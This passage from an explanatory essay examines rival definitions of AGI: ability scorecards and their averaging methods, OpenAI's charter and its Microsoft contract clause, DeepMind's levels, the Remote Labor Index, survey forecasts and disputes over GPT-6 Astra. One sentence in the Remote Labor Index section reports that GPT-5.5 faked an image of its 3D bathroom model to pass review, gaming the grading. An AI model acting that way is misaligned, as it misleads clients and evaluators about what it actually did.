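His results for GPT-5 were 58% at p = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and about zero at −0.5 and −1. Joining these five points with straight lines and averaging gives about 24%, matching his published figure. GPT-4 scores 7%.

GPT-5 scored zero for storage. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero, and a harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence.

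This number strongly affects the geometric mean. The published 16% corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks. The formula as printed uses scores from 0 to 100, which makes the floor one millionth of a percentage point and the geometric mean about 10%. With a true zero, the mean would be 0%, and with a floor of one percentage point, it would be about 39%. The coherence-based measure is less sensitive, but it would still range from about 22% with a true zero to about 36% with a floor of one percentage point.

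Calculations from the current scores show how much depends on the zero for storage. The second column of figures leaves storage out, and the third shows the result if GPT-5 had earned 30% of the marks for it, an improvement that Fourati also simulates.

| Method | Fourati's result | Storage left out | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 63% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 58% | 54% |
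| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% | 49% |
| Coherence-based measure | 24% | 58% | 54% |

Without the zero, the four methods differ by at most 10 points. The rest of GPT-5's profile is uneven, but not enough for the choice of mean to matter much. The 24% therefore mainly reflects GPT-5's score of zero on one of the ten abilities. If a memory tool earned 30% of the marks for storage, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but the coherence-based measure would more than double. Anyone who prefers the stricter measure has even more reason to settle first whether memory tools count.

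Fourati cites outside evidence for his measure: versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentages come from unrelated scales. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't require remembering anything from the day before, so GPT-5 must have done badly on it for a reason other than the zero that lowers its coherence score.

His general point about imbalance is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with it. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no ability to store memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. But how much a weakness matters depends on the task, so no single value of p is right for every task. For example, a model needs to remember last week to manage a patient's treatment, but not to prove a theorem in one session.

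The choice of mean affects how far a system appears to be from AGI by this definition, but not whether it has reached it. When scores are capped at 100%, all of these means equal 100% only if every ability score does. Depending on the mean, GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or about a quarter of the way there.

### How well a human list fits a machine

CHC theory describes how people differ from each other, and its factors may not fit machines. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for *phonetic coding*, which includes hearing whether two made-up words rhyme. Both abilities fall under auditory processing, and GPT-5's overall score of 6 out of 10 in that category describes neither well.

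Factor analysis can also miss abilities that everyone has. If all adults could resume a half-finished job equally well after a night's sleep, no test of this ability would distinguish one adult from another, and it would not appear as a factor. A machine might lack such an ability and still do well on every test that psychologists developed to compare people.

A defender of the scorecard can reply that the standard is human-level ability, so the list should come from humans, and that it doesn't matter whether a machine's abilities form the same groups as long as it can do everything on the list. This defends the scorecard well as a checklist, although the checklist may have gaps. It doesn't justify using correlations between human abilities to predict how a machine will do on an untested task, for the same reason that a human exam can mislead when a machine takes it. Fourati's argument has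 a similar weakness where it relies on the positive manifold, because abilities that support each other in people may not do so in a machine.

How the list divides abilities also matters more under the stricter means. Earlier versions of CHC theory treated storing and retrieving memories as one ability. If the list did the same and gave that ability 20% of the total weight, GPT-5 would score 20% on it. Its arithmetic mean would still be 57%, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15%, with Fourati's floor, to about 49%. Dividing abilities more finely lowers the geometric mean. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 5% under an unweighted geometric mean of its five parts, because GPT-5 got no marks for card sorting.

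*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, distinguishes CHC theory from its use in scoring AI. The theory has the advantage that nobody devised it to make AI pass or fail. But researchers chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results for AI, and the paper says they should disclose those choices.

*A Definition of AGI* gives every ability the same weight. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts results on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it may not predict them in AI. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights would not change GPT-5's total much. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower it to 52%, and leaving out speed and auditory processing would raise it to 60%.

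A harder objection is that broad ability may have different causes in people and in models. Someone who knows a lot of history, chemistry and economics must have a good long-term memory, because they had to store what they learned. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 out of 10 for storing anything new. Its knowledge comes from training that ended before anyone used the model. In a person, these scores would suggest severe amnesia that began in adulthood.

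Models' abilities tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many of these abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used in training. Large differences in the amount of training could therefore produce something like the positive manifold, even if no model had a general ability like g.

Testing the ten abilities separately is a partial answer, because graders don't have to infer a model's memory from its knowledge. But each test still covers only a small sample of the ability. A model gets full marks in arithmetic if it scores above 95% on a standard set of word problems, has not memorised the answers, and can cope with small changes to the questions. Without those last two checks, a model that had learned the test questions better than the arithmetic could get full marks. In the kiwi problem described earlier, for example,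 an irrelevant detail led several models to the wrong answer.

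## Definitions by work, and the forecast dates they produce

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an ability-based standard that counts only the abilities people pay for. Under it, a system that does a company's accounts only has to do them better than an accountant, whether or not it understands money.

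The charter's definition is hard to apply, even though work has prices and customers. "Most" could mean most jobs, most hours of work or most of the money paid for it. The charter also doesn't specify whether the system has to beat an average worker or the best one, or whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

OpenAI has also defined AGI without mentioning work. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet that definition and still do worse than people at most jobs, for example because it lost track of any project that lasted several months.

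### Levels set by skilled adults

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to make the human comparison more exact by rating systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). They leave out physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also say AGI doesn't have to think or understand in a human-like way.

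| Level | Standard of performance | Example that does one kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the 1990s chess computer |
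| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, which makes the standard much higher than it looks. If one adult in ten could program, a system as good as the median programmer would be better than about 95% of all adults but would only just reach level 2 for programming.

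To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because they thought the chatbots were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks, such as mathematics. A version of the paper revised in September 2025 keeps the rating and the 2023 examples, so the rating isn't a fresh assessment. Mathematics is no longer a good reason for it, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics on the scorecard of human abilities.

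Other reasons for saying AI falls short have held up longer. Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?*, earlier in 2026, that AI had still not reached the "Competent" level because nearly everyone could do better than AI at running projects longer than two or three days, finding their way around a simple website, or dealing with someone trying to cheat them. His examples come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, and some may not apply to it.

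Nobody can calculate the rating, because Morris and colleagues did not specify a set of tasks. They also leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their requirement of "most" tasks, which a system could meet while failing many. Google DeepMind researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. This moves DeepMind away from definitions by work and toward the scorecard approach.

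Morris and colleagues think the definition in OpenAI's charter fits their "Exceptional" level best. Todd reads it as requiring that employers would prefer an AI for almost any job. Both readings are stricter than the charter's wording. A system that did slightly better than the typical worker in 60% of jobs would outperform humans at most work in an ordinary sense, but it would be far below the 99th percentile that "Exceptional" requires.

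### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

This vagueness mattered more once the word appeared in a contract. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, had rights to use OpenAI's technology. It could lose some of those rights if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a financial reason to dispute that declaration.

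The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A court could apply that test more easily than the charter's definition, but profit depends on much besides ability, including how many competitors a company has and whether it charges for its system. A mediocre system could therefore pass the test when a brilliant one would not.

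In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms. Microsoft secured rights to the technology until 2032, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel took the decision away from an interested party, but its members would still have needed to agree on what counted as AGI.

They never had to, because the companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Exame adds that these payments don't depend on AGI either, that the panel no longer exists, and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

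Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported another revision in July, but the April terms had already ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. OpenAI also published new principles in April, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that they put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

The companies may have had other reasons for the change, since OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon. But dates and a payment limit are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. News coverage did not keep to one definition either. *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM, explains AGI as AI that is at least as smart as humans, which is closer to OpenAI's other wording than to the charter.

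### Paying clients as the judges

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also tests the charter's idea directly, by giving AI systems paid work and checking whether a client would accept the results. Its 240 freelance projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of work they had already done.

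Each project has a written brief, the client's input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

An AI system gets the brief and the files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The system passes if both are true, and the share of projects it passes is its *automation rate*. The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

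The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. The judges described about 46% of the AI work as poor and about 36% as incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. About 18% of the work had corrupted files.

Scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results for three newer models:

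| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to better models and partly due to improvements the testers made to the software around them. Each model now works on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours. A second AI agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the model revises it. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other two up to $50. Since half of the projects cost a human client no more than $200, a successful project that used the full $150 would often save little money.

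Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much money the systems would have earned. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, which were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2% of the money. Manus was therefore about twice as far along if "most economically valuable work" is measured by the number of projects rather than by their dollar value.

### Why the score can stay low while exam scores rise

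GPT-5 got 57% on the scorecard of human abilities and 1.7% on these projects. One reason for the gap is that a test-taker earns marks for each correct answer, while a client rejects the whole job if an important part is wrong. Suppose a project has 20 parts and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it will get the whole project right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

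This can't be the whole explanation, because longer projects would then usually be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at shorter jobs such as transcribing a piece of music.

The kind of work seems to matter more. Most exams consist of text, and Mazeika and colleagues found that AI did best on projects that were mainly text, code, simple images or audio. Many failures came from systems that could not check their own work, especially when checking required looking around a 3D model or playing a game. A system that can answer many questions about architecture may still fail to detect that a house changes shape between two of its drawings.

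The same weakness affects AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of the human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the human judges had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D model to discover this.

Results on separate tasks look very different. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark on which models came close to human professionals at tasks such as writing and web research. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks and found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. AI can help a worker a lot with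 such tasks even when only the worker can turn the results into a finished job.

The automation rate also doesn't measure the distance from the typical freelancer, because the human standard for each project is one professional's finished work, which passes by definition. Nobody gave the same brief to a second professional, and some would surely have fallen short. The typical adult, who has never used design software, would probably fail nearly all the 3D projects. Fable 5 could therefore be far below a specialist in each field and still above most people.

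A high score would also be inconclusive, because the projects exclude physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tests use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

The work people do also changes. Mazeika and colleagues note that when electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people learned other jobs that calculators couldn't do. AI might similarly outperform humans at most of the work of 2025 but not at most of the work they do later. Mazeika and colleagues think this is less likely with AI, because a system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too.

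### Two questions and a gap of 69 years

A definition of this kind can change a forecast a great deal. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports their answers to two questions that seem to be about nearly the same event.

In the survey, 1,714 participants were asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about *full automation of labor*, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, went to 774 participants. For both questions, participants were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs that inherently require a human, such as serving on a jury.

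| Chance that it is feasible | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The later pair of dates is 69 years apart. Neither is the median of the years participants named. Each participant gave three combinations of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve Fᵢ(t) to them, showing that person's probability for each year t. They then averaged the curves of all n participants,

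F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t),

and reported the year in which F(t) reached 50%. Committed sceptics can move this date a long way. If a third of participants thought the event practically impossible, the average would not reach 50% until the other two thirds put the chance at 75%.

Taken literally, the answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Deciding which task comes next and fitting the results together also look like tasks, so the need for them doesn't seem to make an occupation more than a list of tasks.

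Grace and colleagues assigned participants to the questions at random, so the two groups should have been similar, and both answered in the same month. Greater optimism or later news in one group can't plausibly explain a gap this large. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Something about the questions must be responsible.

The experiment can't tell us what, because the questions differed in more than their definitions:

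- Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, participants had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to go.

Thinking about a surgeon may remind people how much a job involves. Grace and colleagues suggest that "occupation" may also have made participants think of physical work, or of whether employers would replace people, despite the instructions. To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers would have to change "task" to "occupation" and nothing else.

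Even with a single definition, the format of the question changes the forecast a lot. Participants who named the years in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible put the 50% point 17 years away. Answers from those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Some of the 69-year difference may therefore come from something other than what people think "human-level" means.

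The gap doesn't show which date is better, or that either is reliable. Grace and colleagues warn that their participants are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that such large effects of wording are a reason not to rely on any one answer. The dates are also old. In the 2022 survey, the 50% points were 2060 and 2164, so a little over a year of progress made them 13 and 48 years earlier.

### Dates from other groups

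More recent forecasts use other definitions. In July 2026 Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Neither definition requires a system to be able to do anyone's job. The first requires it to pass a set of tests including a simple Turing test, a school mathematics exam, an old video game and Winograd schemas (the pronoun problems described earlier). The second requires harder tests, including assembling a model car and passing a longer Turing test with determined judges.

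The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a much more demanding standard than Metaculus. The system must be for sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

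| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes a set of simpler tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model | October 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI on sale beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
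| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The two Metaculus dates in this table are fairly good evidence that stricter definitions give later dates, because the same site produced both in the same month, though not necessarily from the same forecasters. Comparisons between the groups are much weaker evidence. AI researchers, members of a forecasting website and a selected panel may expect different things even when they use the same words, and AI progressed rapidly in the three years between the surveys.

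The definition behind the 2050 date is in some ways easier to meet than the one behind the 2047 date, since it leaves out physical work and lets AI cost five times as much as a person. The 2050 forecasters had also seen the models of 2026, yet they gave a later date than the researchers of 2023. This suggests that the two groups differ in outlook, or that other details of the question matter.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming they agreed before 2100, not the year in which it would exist. The experts' median probability of agreement before 2100 was 80%. Someone who gave both median answers, 80% and 2050, would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and their overall probability would not reach 50% until later.

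## GPT-6 Astra and the quarrel over which definition to use

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally said, "I do think we're there," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

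Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. The rest of Huang's post was about the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra and the 400,000 coming next. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his claim false, but it does make his word weak evidence for it.

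A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had said what he meant by the term. Brockman had called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Huang had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

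The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered both of them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the release, he called the model impressive. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated by the notes Astra kept while playing ARC's games. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He was harsher about Huang's post. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports him also saying that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, because progress in areas such as programming doesn't show general ability.

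### Which tests Astra has taken

To fill a gap in the announcements, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. It says no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra has direct results on many recent benchmarks besides ARC's. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. We can't tell from these scores whether Astra is at human level unless we also know how people do on the same tasks. The average person would get almost none of the FrontierMath problems right but can use a computer fairly well.

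For the imitation game and the *Lovelace Test*, the Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. Those models' success at the imitation game probably carries over to Astra, but that's a guess until someone runs the game with it.

A system passes the Lovelace Test if it can produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. Modern LLMs seem to pass far too easily, because their designers can't explain in any detail how the models produce most of their text. The test partly measures how much the designers know, since the same model would start to fail if researchers worked out the full explanation, even though its writing hadn't changed.

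Researchers have not directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that the proposed tests measure. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, requires a body, because the machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Nilsson Employment Test asks whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid for, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. But Tech Trenches found no result in Astra's launch materials for GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. The missing result doesn't show that Astra did badly, but OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era" without the result most relevant to the company's own definition.

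Some of the most striking evidence from September comes from a system other than Astra. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The AGI Society rightly refuses to credit Astra with the whole achievement. Someone who counts everything OpenAI has built as one system could credit that system with it, but Huang and Brockman were talking about Astra.

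### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

When Marcus says Astra isn't AGI, he relies partly on a list he published long before. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient people. They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but the order of the list makes it fairly clear.

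| Task | Human level it assumes |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists, motives and jokes | Ordinary adult |
| Do the same for a new novel, reading between the lines | Ordinary adult |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
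| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The most proficient people |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient people |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The most proficient people |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | The most proficient people |

The same system doesn't have to do all the tasks, but ten separate programs would not count. The judges will consider what is feasible with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. The judges can therefore count a task that AI could do but nobody has tried.

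A machine that did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would score six. To reach the threshold of eight, it would also need two of the last four tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Probably no one alive could do eight of these tasks, so Marcus and Brundage are in effect comparing AI with the combined abilities of many exceptional people. Even the "ordinary adult" tasks are uneven in difficulty. A later clarification asks for obituaries of New York Times quality, which most adults couldn't write.

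Forrester, a research and consulting firm, and a reader who commented on the bet both object that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. They are right if the list is a definition, but Marcus and Brundage call eight successes "strong evidence" of generality. That makes success sufficient to indicate generality but leaves open what failure would mean. A system could succeed at six of the tasks, match nearly every living person at them, and still lose Brundage the bet.

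Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two of the ten. This is an estimate, not a test result, but if he's right, Astra fails at least two of the four tasks for ordinary adults. If it can't follow a film or a novel as well as most people can, that is a stronger argument against human-level ability, and so against Huang's claim, than its failure to win a Pulitzer.

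Astra seems most likely to succeed at two of the tasks. Its success at ARC's games is some evidence that it could learn a new video game, though ARC's games are short and wait for the player to act, while the task covers almost any game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task. But one proof, checked by a company with strong reason to make the effort, falls far short of the test Marcus and Brundage suggest, which requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

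### Moved goalposts and bad tests

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics said that it had won by brute force. The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that once a machine has solved a problem, people no longer regard solving it as evidence of intelligence, a pattern known as the *AI effect*. A popular summary, known as Tesler's theorem, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If everyone judged machines this way, no machine could ever reach the human level, because each test would stop counting once a machine passed it.

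The reply is that some tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, and we often discover this only when something unexpected passes them. Melanie Mitchell uses an old example in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been stopping in response to the questioner's small, unintended movements. Nobody would accuse Pfungst of moving the goalposts, even though he added a new condition to a test Hans had already passed.

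His objection was good because he had found failures that we wouldn't expect from anyone who could do arithmetic. The skin-lesion network that relied on rulers, and the language models that solved one sentence of a Winograd pair but not its twin, failed in similar ways. The critics of Deep Blue hadn't found ordinary chess positions that it couldn't handle. They had learned that a machine can play superb chess without being intelligent in other ways, which is a fact about chess as a test. If chess was a bad test of general intelligence after 1997, it had been a bad test before, and we had learned just as little from the many earlier programs that lost to people.

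It also helps to know when someone first made an objection. Hofstadter warned about the Winograd challenge, and ARC Prize about ARC-AGI-3, before any machine had succeeded at them. An objection that appears only after a machine succeeds may still be correct, but it needs better evidence, because people then have a motive to look for objections.

By this standard, Forrester's complaint about Marcus is only partly fair. The firm says that he helped to develop the 2025 scorecard of human abilities and then "shifted the debate" to his ten tasks. But the tasks are older than both the scorecard and Astra, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. There also seems to be no official scorecard result for Astra, so he didn't abandon a test it had passed. The complaint is fair in that he has put his name to two standards that may give different answers, and he chose the more demanding one when he replied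 to Huang.

People also loosen definitions of AGI, which makes it easier to reach. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that the field used to redefine the boundary between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas AI companies are now trying to erase it. Marcus had complained about this well before Astra. He objects in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* to the reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI to define AGI by $100 billion in profits. By that definition, he says, the iPhone achieved AGI long ago.

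His example shows that a stipulated definition can be wrong. Everyone agrees that an iPhone isn't generally intelligent, so a definition that includes it fails as an account of general intelligence, even if it was useful in a contract. Marcus makes a similar argument about definitions based on work. Companies could automate every job with a separate specialised program, and none of those programs would be general. The same kind of argument works against definitions that are too strict, because a standard that implies ordinary people lack general intelligence isn't a standard for human-level intelligence.

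### Comparing like with like

Such arguments rule out some definitions, but the many that remain still have to specify a fair comparison with people. One mistake is to measure machines against an idealised human, a habit Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. Anyone who reads the threshold of eight as the minimum for AGI makes this mistake. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

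Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two further mistakes in their work on anthropocentric bias. One is mechanistic chauvinism, discussed earlier, which is dismissing a strategy because people don't use it. The other is overlooking side conditions that can make a competent system fail. Someone who had seen only Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 might have made the second mistake and concluded that Astra couldn't learn the harder games, when the main obstacle was that the common harness kept discarding its reasoning.

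Mitchell worries more about the opposite error, giving a machine too much credit for a right answer. In The Yale Review, she observes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, while an LLM can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks similar. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't assume that a baby who looks at the right picture has the concept, so they spend years learning to design control experiments that rule out simpler explanations.

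Both warnings call for much the same experiments. A researcher can retest a failure without the side conditions to see whether competence is really missing, and retest a success without the possible shortcuts to see whether the competence is real. Pfungst could have found that Hans still did arithmetic well behind a screen. Someone who runs only one kind of test will get results that lean towards the conclusion they started with.

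A fair comparison also requires deciding which abilities to compare. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Several of the definitions described earlier also exclude physical abilities.

Mitchell criticises the belief that a pure, rational intelligence can be separated from "the messy world of bodies, emotions, and caring". In her view, human thinking depends on looking for information, intervening in the world, keeping track of others and caring what happens to them. If she's right, a test of purely cognitive ability would leave out part of what makes human cognition work. She sees the strange, inconsistent mistakes of LLMs as a sign that any models of the world they have are unlike ours.

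Her evidence is better support for the claim that LLMs aren't human-like than for the claim that they need bodies to reach the human level. Inconsistent mistakes could have causes other than the lack of a body. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who blames them on how poorly the models generalise, and a robot with the same weakness would make them too.

Agüera y Arcas also thinks that abilities are closely linked, but he draws a more optimistic conclusion about machines. Musser reports his argument that predicting text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. In people, language and reasoning are separable, since some who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He sees no such clean separation in LLMs. If he's right, abilities divide differently in people and machines,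 so studying how they fit together in people can't settle which ones belong together in an LLM.

### What the answer is for

Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of an account of understanding should depend on what the machine is for. This would make some disputes easier to settle. Their review opens by asking whether teaching systems understand the material and whether AI therapists understand their patients. Someone who asks these questions usually has a decision to make, and that decision limits which definitions are relevant.

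Someone buying software to plan delivery routes might naturally use an ability-based account and ask how often the software finds a good route. But in the Manhattan study described earlier, the network trained on shortest routes did almost perfectly until it had to take a detour. If roads will sometimes be closed, the buyer would also want to know whether the software has a coherent map. So even for a tool, evidence about how it works inside can help predict its performance in untested conditions.

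A therapist has to understand a particular person. A model that could answer any exam question about depression might not know why this patient stopped sleeping in March. For that, it would need the right history with the patient, or at least good notes from someone who had it. Whether it also needs feelings depends on what people want from it. A health service that counts only recoveries may not care, but a patient who wants somebody to share their grief would care a great deal. Both could be right about what the model does and still disagree about whether it understands.

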